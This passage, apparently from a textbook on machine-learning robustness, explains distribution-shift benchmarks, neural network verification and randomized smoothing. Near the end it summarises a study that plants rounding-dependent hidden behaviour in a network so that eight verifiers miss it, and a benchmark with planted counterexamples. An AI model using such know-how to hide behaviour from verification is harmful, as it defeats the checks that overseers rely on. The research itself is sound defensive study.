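Koh and colleagues included only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in accuracy, so the ten in WILDS are not a fair sample of real shifts. They left out others where accuracy hardly fell, such as driving scenes from different places and Yelp reviews by different users. WILDS therefore shows how much damage a real shift can do, but it can't be used to estimate the typical drop.

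### Effective robustness

Suppose one network scores 80% on the old data and 75% on the new, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the new data, but it lost 14 points where the first lost only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to argue that a measure of robustness should take the old accuracy into account. They compare each network with ordinary networks that do equally well on the old data. Its effective robustness is

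ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f)),

where β(acc_old(f)) is the accuracy on the new data that one would predict from the accuracy on the old.

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found that the prediction is close to a straight line:

acc_new = 1.11 × acc_old − 20.2.

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old test set, so the line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new one. It actually scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. If a new training method raised its accuracy on the new set to 70% without changing its accuracy on the old one, its effective robustness would be 3.3 points.

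This line must be wrong at the top of the scale, where it predicts only 90.8% accuracy on the new data for a network that makes no mistakes on the old data. Taori and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting the line on a scale that stretches percentages near 0 and 100.

A network can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the new data with a defence minus the accuracy of the same network without it. On one of the video datasets that Shankar and co-authors built from similar frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than other networks with similar accuracy on the original data, but they started from so much lower accuracy that an undefended network still did better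 on the difficult frames.

### From artificial corruptions to real shifts

Taori and colleagues used effective robustness to check whether progress on artificial corruptions carries over to real data. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including 38 kinds of corruption, several adversarial attacks and seven real shifts. The real shifts included ImageNetV2, the video frames and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. Eighty-six of the networks had some defence, such as adversarial training or training on altered images.

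The defences worked against corruptions but did little for real shifts. Among the networks not trained in the ordinary way, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Several networks were far more robust to corruptions than their accuracy would predict, yet had almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

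This low correlation is the main evidence that robustness to artificial corruption and robustness to a change of dataset are different properties. The correlation is low partly for a technical reason: effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied only between about −1 and 2 points, and some of that variation is sampling error, so no other measure could have predicted it very well. But the narrow range is also disappointing, because the defences were supposed to widen it.

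Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several real shifts, and the gains were small. EfficientNet-L2, a network trained with 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 predicted by the fitted line, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Another network trained with the same additional images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

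The defences did help on some real shifts. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, a combination of two methods that alter the training images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than without the defence. Koh and colleagues also mention that training on artificially blurred images improved accuracy on naturally blurred photographs. A defence can evidently help on a real shift that resembles the changes used in training, but Taori and colleagues found that a good average over many corruptions does not indicate robustness to real shifts in general.

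Their networks are now old, ranging from AlexNet to designs from around 2020, and most were trained only on ImageNet. Many later networks are first trained on huge collections of web images. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* reports that methods building on such networks have greatly improved results on benchmarks of this kind. It is unclear whether the methods themselves have improved or only the networks they start from.

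### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern on ImageNetV2 turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted their accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a line. The line fitted best on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy by Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for flip probabilities:

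Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = u · Φ⁻¹(acc_old) + v.

For satellite images from later years, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between models. Longer training, more data from the old population or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

Here the error on the old data predicted the error on the new data precisely, even though the two were often far apart. Ben-David et al.'s bound wouldn't lead one to expect this. It limits how far the new error can exceed the old, so it gives a precise prediction only when the two are nearly equal.

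Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each image a difficulty t and each network a skill s, and let the network label the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

On the probit scale, accuracy is a linear function of skill. This holds for each test set, so networks' accuracies on one set plotted against their accuracies on the other also fall on a straight line. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, every network moves down the scale by the same distance. A drop of 0.3 lowers one network's accuracy from 80% to 71% and another's from 90% to 84%. Better networks can therefore lose fewer percentage points without being more robust in any special sense.

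Where models follow these lines, the classifier with the highest accuracy on the old data should also be the best on the new data, but Miller and colleagues found shifts where this fails. On Camelyon17-WILDS, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies at the fifth hospital ranging from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy at the training hospitals was therefore no help in choosing between these models.

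Plain Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern, and the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the researchers gave the noise the same covariance as the images, the figure rose to 93%. Their mathematical model predicts this. Noise of equal size in every direction is large compared with the data in directions where the images hardly vary, so it does most harm to classifiers that rely on those directions. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on clean images but rely on those directions to very different degrees.

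### Shortcuts that still work on the new data

In Recht and colleagues' model, a more skilled network is more likely to classify each image correctly. That need not be true if some networks owe their accuracy to a misleading cue, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not everywhere else. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a chest X-ray dataset in which images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after making the diagnosis, so a classifier that relies on tubes will miss patients who still need one.

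Researchers have developed special training methods to stop classifiers from relying on such cues, but with poor results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods on seven image datasets in a common test suite, DomainBed, and found that carefully implemented standard training did as well as any of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent testing. On Camelyon17-WILDS, the three special methods that Koh and colleagues tried reached between 59.5% and 68.4% accuracy at the fifth hospital, compared with 70.3% for standard training.

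*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) explains these failures, and accuracy on the line, by arguing that misleading cues are still useful on the new data in many benchmarks. If so, the results don't show that such cues do little harm in practice. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a proper test requires the relation between cue and label to reverse in the new data, or at least become much weaker.

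A small change between datasets may not reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the presence of a tube matches the diagnosis of collapsed lung in 90% of X-rays at an old hospital and 85% at a new one. A classifier that only looks for tubes is right at those rates, while one that examines the lungs is right 80% of the time at any hospital. The tube detector is more accurate at both hospitals, so higher accuracy on the old data goes with higher accuracy on the new, and teaching a classifier to ignore tubes appears to make it worse. The order reverses only when the match falls below 80%. At a clinic that X-rays patients before any treatment, there are no tubes, so the tube detector would miss every collapsed lung.

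In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that when a shift meets their conditions for exposing a reliance on misleading cues, the strong positive relation between accuracy before and after the shift, known as accuracy on the line, disappears. They found this relation in most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they examined, and they consider such datasets unsuitable for judging methods meant to remove misleading cues. They recommend using benchmarks without accuracy on the line and not averaging results across datasets. In a later version of the paper, they suggest looking for data in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the usual correlations.

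The argument is convincing about what these benchmarks fail to test, but a hospital that resembles the test hospital can still use their results to estimate how accurate a classifier would be there. A benchmark that lacks a linear relation between accuracy on the original and shifted data isn't necessarily a good test, because changes in misleading cues are not the only thing that can break the relation. Gaussian noise broke it on CIFAR-10 without changing any such cues. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can even make the relation negative. A benchmark chosen only because it lacks the relation could therefore end up testing sensitivity to noise.

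### Groups that disappear in the average

A positive relation between models' accuracy on old and new data over a whole dataset can also hide a negative one in part of it. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes*, found real datasets in which models that did better on the old data did worse on the new. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for this negative relation within parts of benchmarks where the overall relation is positive.

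Their method, OODSelect, has three steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the old data and measure the accuracy of each on held-out old data.
2. Record which of the new examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a set of S new examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on the old data.

There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty for any difference between S and their sum. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used one group of models for the search and another to compute the final correlation, so the result can't be a quirk of the models that guided the selection.

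They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The largest sets they found were:

| Dataset | New data | New examples | Largest set with a reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | Other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
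| VLCS (objects) | Another image collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | A camera in another place | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects) | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

(The two Camelyon17 hospitals are not the one that WILDS uses for its official test.)

The models had to detect whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding. The correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 over all the new X-rays, but −0.60 over the selected 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central part of the chest or with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. A hospital that chose the model with the best average accuracy could therefore get a worse one for these patients.

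In the wildlife data, the selected photographs tended to show animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The others looked more like the training data. Some, for example, showed bobcats in the middle of the picture in daylight.

Searching for a negative correlation tends to produce one, so the selected sets need to be compared with others. Random sets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. Sets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the method does not simply pick out hard or wrongly labelled images. The selection also did not favour one label, since images without a finding made up 39% of the selected X-rays and 38% of all X-rays. This counts against the explanation that the better models only report "no finding" less readily, which would make them do worse on healthy patients and better on sick ones.

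A correlation of −0.60 means that models with higher accuracy on the old data tend to do worse on the selected patients, but it doesn't show by how much. The gap could be ten points or half a point. The method also needs correct labels for the new data and hundreds of trained models, so a hospital can't use it before installation to find out which of its patients are at risk. Someone still has to describe the groups it finds in terms that a doctor could recognize, as with the pleural conditions.

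### Test styles in the training data

Training on web images makes comparisons between real datasets hard to interpret, just as it does scores on ImageNet-C. For example, CLIP, a 2021 network that learned to match images with their captions, did remarkably well on sketches, paintings and clip art, which networks trained on ImageNet's photographs had often misclassified. But CLIP's training images included many sketches and paintings.

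Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much of CLIP's success depends on those images. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test images from the web collection LAION and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 11 million other drawings and paintings remained in the collection. To remove the whole style, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the collection. With settings strict enough that about 98% of the images in each group belonged there, they obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way.

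Then they trained CLIP from scratch on different collections of 57 million images and compared its accuracy on the cleaned test sets:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on natural images. The last row is the most informative because the researchers changed only one thing: they replaced 13 million natural images with renditions, which was enough to restore the accuracy. A random selection from LAION differs from the natural images in several ways, since it also contains many ambiguous pictures. This controlled experiment on the training data identifies a cause that a comparison of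 test scores could not.

CLIP did learn something about drawings from photographs, since 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. But most of its apparent ability to generalize to a new style came from having seen that style. The effect was stable between 4 million and 57 million training images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger collections. That is plausible, but their networks were far smaller than the largest models of 2026 and reached only about 40% accuracy even on natural images.

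Web training also complicates effective robustness, which relies on the old test set representing the data a network learned from. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks, without further training, on CIFAR-10 and a re-collected version of it. The accuracy gap between the two test sets was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 helps more on the old test set than on the new one, and the ImageNet-trained networks lacked that advantage. The same effect may partly explain why a web-trained network sits well above the usual line for ImageNet.

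When a developer can foresee a style, training on examples of it is a fairly easy remedy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that networks trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training sets in which a quarter to a half of the images were renditions gave the best overall results.

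## Proving that a network's answer cannot change

Testing a classifier on corrupted images or data from another hospital checks only the inputs in the test. For neural networks, a program called a verifier can sometimes prove a statement about every input in a perturbation set. Verifiers usually work from the network's weights, so unlike sampling, they don't suit a black box.

A network computes a score for each label and answers with the label that has the highest score. If f_y is the score of the right label and f_i the score of another, the statement to prove is

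f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0 for every other label i and every x′ in S(x).

A single x′ that violates the condition is a counterexample and refutes the statement. When nobody knows the right label, as with the duty officer's latest readings, the network's own answer replaces y, and the proof shows only that this answer is stable.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero.

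Suppose a fog classifier has two such units and takes two rescaled readings, x₁ and x₂. Its score for "poor" minus its score for "good" is

g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1.

The instruments show x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and each reading may be off by up to 0.1. So x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The answer "poor" cannot change if g is positive for every pair of values in these ranges.

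The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound at each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. Both are always positive, so both units are on. The lower bound on g is then 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, and the upper bound is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove that the answer cannot change.

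The lower limit is too pessimistic because it assumes two values of x₁ at once. The sum is smallest when x₁ is 0.4, but the difference is largest when x₁ is 0.6. A better method keeps the formulas in terms of the inputs until the end. Since both units are on,

g = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 2x₂ − 0.1,

which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. That proves the answer "poor" for every pair of readings in the set. Carrying such limits from layer to layer is known as bound propagation.

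### Units that may be on or off

Now suppose the second sensor is less reliable, and x₂ could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ then ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, so the second unit may be on or off, and no single linear formula describes it. A verifier can instead enclose its output in a region with straight edges. If z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the output h of the unit satisfies

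h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, these limits form a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU, which is why researchers call this the triangular relaxation. Here l = −0.1 and u = 0.5, so h is at most 5/6 × (z + 0.1). Therefore

g ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 5/6 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) − 0.1.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.067. This bound is lower than the true minimum of g, which is 0.1, because the triangle contains values of h that the unit can't produce. The bound is still positive, so the proof succeeds.

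The triangle grows as the range of z widens. If x₂ can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0, z ranges from −0.6 to 0.5 and the lower bound on g falls to −0.009. The proof fails, although g is still never below 0.1.

The verifier can then split the problem into two cases:

- If the second unit is on, g = 2x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
- If it is off, g = x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.4.

Both cases are positive, so the answer is safe over the whole set. This method is called branch and bound. In a larger network, fixing one unit leaves others undecided, so the verifier computes new bounds for each half and splits again wherever they are too loose. With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ combinations, but good bounds often settle many of them at once. A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of a unit, which works well when there are few inputs.

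### Exact solvers and the aircraft networks

Another approach describes the network exactly and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. For each undecided unit, the description includes a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 these inequalities force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. The solver looks for readings that satisfy all the inequalities and make g zero or negative. If there are none, it has proved the property. Allowing a to take any value from 0 to 1 gives exactly the triangle above.

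Much of this field goes back to Reluplex, which Katz and co-authors presented in 2017. It adapted the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to networks with ReLU units. Katz and co-authors also showed that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every network.

The researchers tried Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. They wrote ten properties, each covering a whole region of situations rather than the surroundings of one input. They checked four properties on every network and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. At first, the tasks took between seconds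 and days, and some never finished.

Verifying small networks is now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three verifiers each settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that computes bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139, so splitting evidently makes a large difference even on small networks.

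### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Soundness alone is easy, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete, as the fog example shows. Branch and bound can be both for ReLU networks, because their units have only finitely many combinations of on and off states.

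A search for adversarial examples that reports "proved" whenever it finds none is not sound, however thorough it is. SobolBox, a tool in the 2025 competition, spreads sample points over the input set, refines the most extreme ones, and may report a property as proved if none of the points violates it. On a benchmark of 100 logic puzzles written as neural networks, with known answers, SobolBox got 10 right and 33 wrong, and left the rest open. Three other verifiers solved all 100.

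"Given enough time" is an important condition. Ladner and colleagues describe tests of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won in both 2025 and 2026, on networks trained to make proofs easier. Each network labelled 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image to prove that changing each colour value by up to a stated limit could not lead to a wrong label.

| Network | Largest change | Clean accuracy | Proved correct | Unsettled |
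|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the verifier can't show which network is more robust, although the wide network looks less so. Depending on the unsettled cases, the share of images classified correctly under every allowed change is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the other.

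These networks are also less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-18 in PRBench, which classified almost 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but had no resistance to strong attacks.

### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, has run since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets 0 for an undecided task, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score on average only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

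Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, with nine more benchmarks in an extended track. α,β-CROWN came first in the regular track with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and runs on a graphics processor. For each undecided unit, it replaces the two lower edges of the triangle with a single line and adjusts the line's slope to get the tightest bound.

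The table shows how many tasks it settled in 2025, by proof or counterexample, on networks of different sizes.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| ResNets (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
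| ResNet (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is almost 2,000 times as large as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every task on it. Those tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. The result is much less impressive than VGG16's size suggests, because when only a few pixels can change, most units can't switch between on and off, and the verifier has little to split.

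In the transformer tasks, every colour value can change by up to 1/255, or one brightness step. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, such as multiplying two computed values. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, shrank the transformers to two or three layers to make the tasks feasible. These smaller networks label only about 60% of clean images correctly.

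The percentages don't measure the share of ordinary images a verifier could handle, because the team selected which images to include. For the transformers, it left out images that a simple method could prove safe and images for which an attack found a counterexample. For the ResNets, it left out images that were easy to prove safe but kept some with counterexamples. The team also proposed several of the other benchmarks, and all participants could tune their tools to each benchmark, so α,β-CROWN's lead may be smaller on networks the tools haven't been tuned for.

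The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks. On CIFAR-100 it settled 80% of tasks, up from 64.5% the year before, although the selected images may have differed. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 tasks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organizers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN.

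Even so, the networks in these competitions are tiny compared with the largest models in use. For bigger networks, a statistical method called randomized smoothing can certify answers with high confidence, though not with certainty.

### Proofs about sensor readings

The benchmark on aircraft parts represents measurement error more closely than the image tasks do. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, supplied three networks that use a series of sensor readings to estimate how long a mechanical part will last. They predict a number rather than a label. For the robustness tasks, the company let between 2 and 16 of the readings vary by 5% to 40% and asked whether the prediction stays within given limits. Other tasks check whether the prediction moves in the right direction when readings shift, or falls in an expected range under certain conditions.

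In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 62 tasks, proving 39 properties and refuting 23. So verifying properties about a few hundred sensor readings is practical, but the properties often turn out to be false.

The perturbation sets in these tasks allow a few readings to be badly wrong while hundreds of others are exact. This describes a loose connection or a data-entry error better than it describes ordinary sensor noise, which affects every reading a little. To cover ordinary noise, a company would have to let all 400 to 800 readings vary at once, which would give the verifier more undecided units.

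An airport's classifier that takes ten weather variables as input would probably be easier to verify, because it could be about the size of a network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. In 2026, two tools settled all 1,080 verification tasks on networks of that size, each within 20 seconds.

### Does the set match the errors?

A proof covers only the inputs in S(x). If an engineer allows for a humidity error of two points and the sensor drifts by five, the certificate is still true but does not apply to the sensor's reading. Similarly, a proof about small pixel changes does not cover fog or a new scanner.

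Engineers can also define other sets of inputs to verify. The MetaRoom benchmark uses images from a camera moving in a room, and another benchmark imitates a distribution shift with a generative network. Such sets can be very small. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. The verifier receives only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, so its set also includes combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce. A proof over this larger set is still valid for the real images, but a counterexample might be an image that could never occur.

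The same problem arises with weather readings. If temperature and dew point readings tend to be too high or too low together, a set that bounds each error separately also contains the unlikely case in which they err in opposite directions. The verifier also checks that case and may refute the property because of it. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's old format for properties could not express linear relations between variables, and that a new version introduced in 2026 was meant to remove such restrictions. With the new version, an engineer should be able to directly bound the error in the difference between temperature and dew point.

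Treating likely and unlikely errors alike can be an advantage when there are few enough inputs that most of the noise falls inside the certified set. Suppose a verifier proves that the fog warning stays the same as long as each of the ten readings is within six standard deviations of its measured value. If the errors are normal, the probability that at least one of them is larger is below one in 50 million, and so is the flip probability. By the 3/N rule, establishing this by plain sampling would take about 150 million draws without a flip, for a single prediction. The calculation doesn't require independent errors, but it relies heavily on the errors staying normal far from the centre of the distribution, and sensors break much more often than once in 50 million readings.

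### Ideal arithmetic and real computers

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. Working from left to right in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, a computer gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, but gets 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1.

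Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding error to build an attack. They added a unit to a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The unit adds up constants whose computed sum depends on the computer's precision or on the order of addition, and one of the possible sums makes the network give wrong labels. In one version, with the same weights and test images, accuracy on a graphics processor was 0.11% when the software handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at a time.

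Szász and colleagues then ran eight well-known verifiers on the altered networks. All eight found the hidden behaviour in the easiest version, where the usual order of addition gives bounds wide enough to include it, but they all missed it when it depended on precision and in the hardest version based on order. None of the eight environments the researchers tried had triggered that last version, but they argue that a verifier should still allow for it, since it is hard to know every order a complex system might use.

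These networks are sabotaged, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks often behave this way. In the fog example, the proof leaves a margin of 0.1, while rounding errors in such a short calculation are smaller than a millionth. An engineer who trusts the network's origin can therefore get some protection by requiring a margin well above the expected rounding error. This doesn't help against a malicious supplier, who can build a network that amplifies a rounding difference as much as needed. Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier would be sound only if the deployed network always performed its operations in the same order and the verifier matched that order, precision and rounding exactly.

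Rounding also causes problems in the competition. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once with an exact check and once allowing a deviation of one in a million. The tool NNV reported 190 proofs on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and won it under the exact check. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, and NNV's score dropped to −1,140 points. This may be because NNV has a method for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

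Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts as proof that another tool was wrong only if it passes the exact check on a reference system. A counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to a borderline task and both earn points.

### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers can also contain programming errors, which are hard to notice because the right answer to a difficult verification problem is usually unknown. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 26 networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples. It trains each network to misclassify the chosen inputs and classify most others correctly, so that standard attacks will not find the counterexamples. The benchmark exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

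A version of this benchmark in the 2025 competition had 50 tasks, all with false properties. NeuralSAT still reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18, and both tools received points for them under the exact check. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 tasks, but its own team had proposed the benchmark.

Errors can also come from the software that verifiers rely on. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case in a footnote. Marabou, a later tool from two of Reluplex's creators, passed part of the transformer problem to a commercial solver. The solver reported that no counterexample existed in cases where one was expected, and a verifier has to treat that result as a proof.

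A better safeguard would be for each verifier to output its proof so that a separate, simpler program could check it. The VNN-COMP organizers want to require this eventually. Until then, a certificate is only as reliable as the program that issued it. An engineer can reduce the risk of a false certificate by running two unrelated verifiers on the same property.

### Stable answers and correct ones

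A provably stable answer can still be wrong, so the proved accuracy figures in the table of CIFAR-10 networks count only images that the network labels correctly and whose label is proved stable. These figures describe one test set, so a network's proved accuracy may be much lower on photographs from another source, even though its proofs for the original photographs remain true.

Experts can sometimes specify the right answer for a whole region of inputs. The ACAS Xu properties, for example, restrict the advice a network may give in certain situations, so a network that always gave the same advice wouldn't automatically pass. An airport could likewise require the answer "poor" whenever humidity and other readings are in a range where its records always show fog. This is much harder for images, because nobody can list the combinations of pixels that make up a tumour.

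## Statistical certificates and certificates for natural changes

Randomized smoothing gives worst-case guarantees for networks that are too large for a verifier. Like flip-probability estimation, it needs only the network's answers, but the guarantee applies to a new classifier built from the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. Its answer is the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

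g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + ε) = c ) is highest.

Here ε is normal noise with a standard deviation of σ in every input value. If f gives the winning label with probability p, and p is more than one half, then g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

This works because, when x moves by a distance r that is short compared with σ, most of the noisy copies could have come from either position, so the mix of answers can't change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the classifier that would lose its majority fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even for that classifier, the winning label keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.25, to 63% after 0.5, and to 50% at 0.58. Since a flat boundary produces exactly these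 figures, nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

The rule that answers "poor" above 95% humidity has such a boundary. With σ set to one point, 97.7% of the noisy copies of a 97% reading get the answer "poor". The formula then gives a radius of two points, exactly the distance to the threshold.

### How many copies it takes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in two steps. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label. Then they classify 100,000 new noisy copies, count how many get that label, and calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, they use it in the formula in place of p, and otherwise the procedure abstains.

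The number of copies limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 99.993%, and the certified radius is 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, that is 0.95, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer and so has an infinite true radius. A million copies with the same label would raise it only to 1.09. In practice, a larger radius requires more noise, and f must then recognize objects in noisier pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with the same noise.

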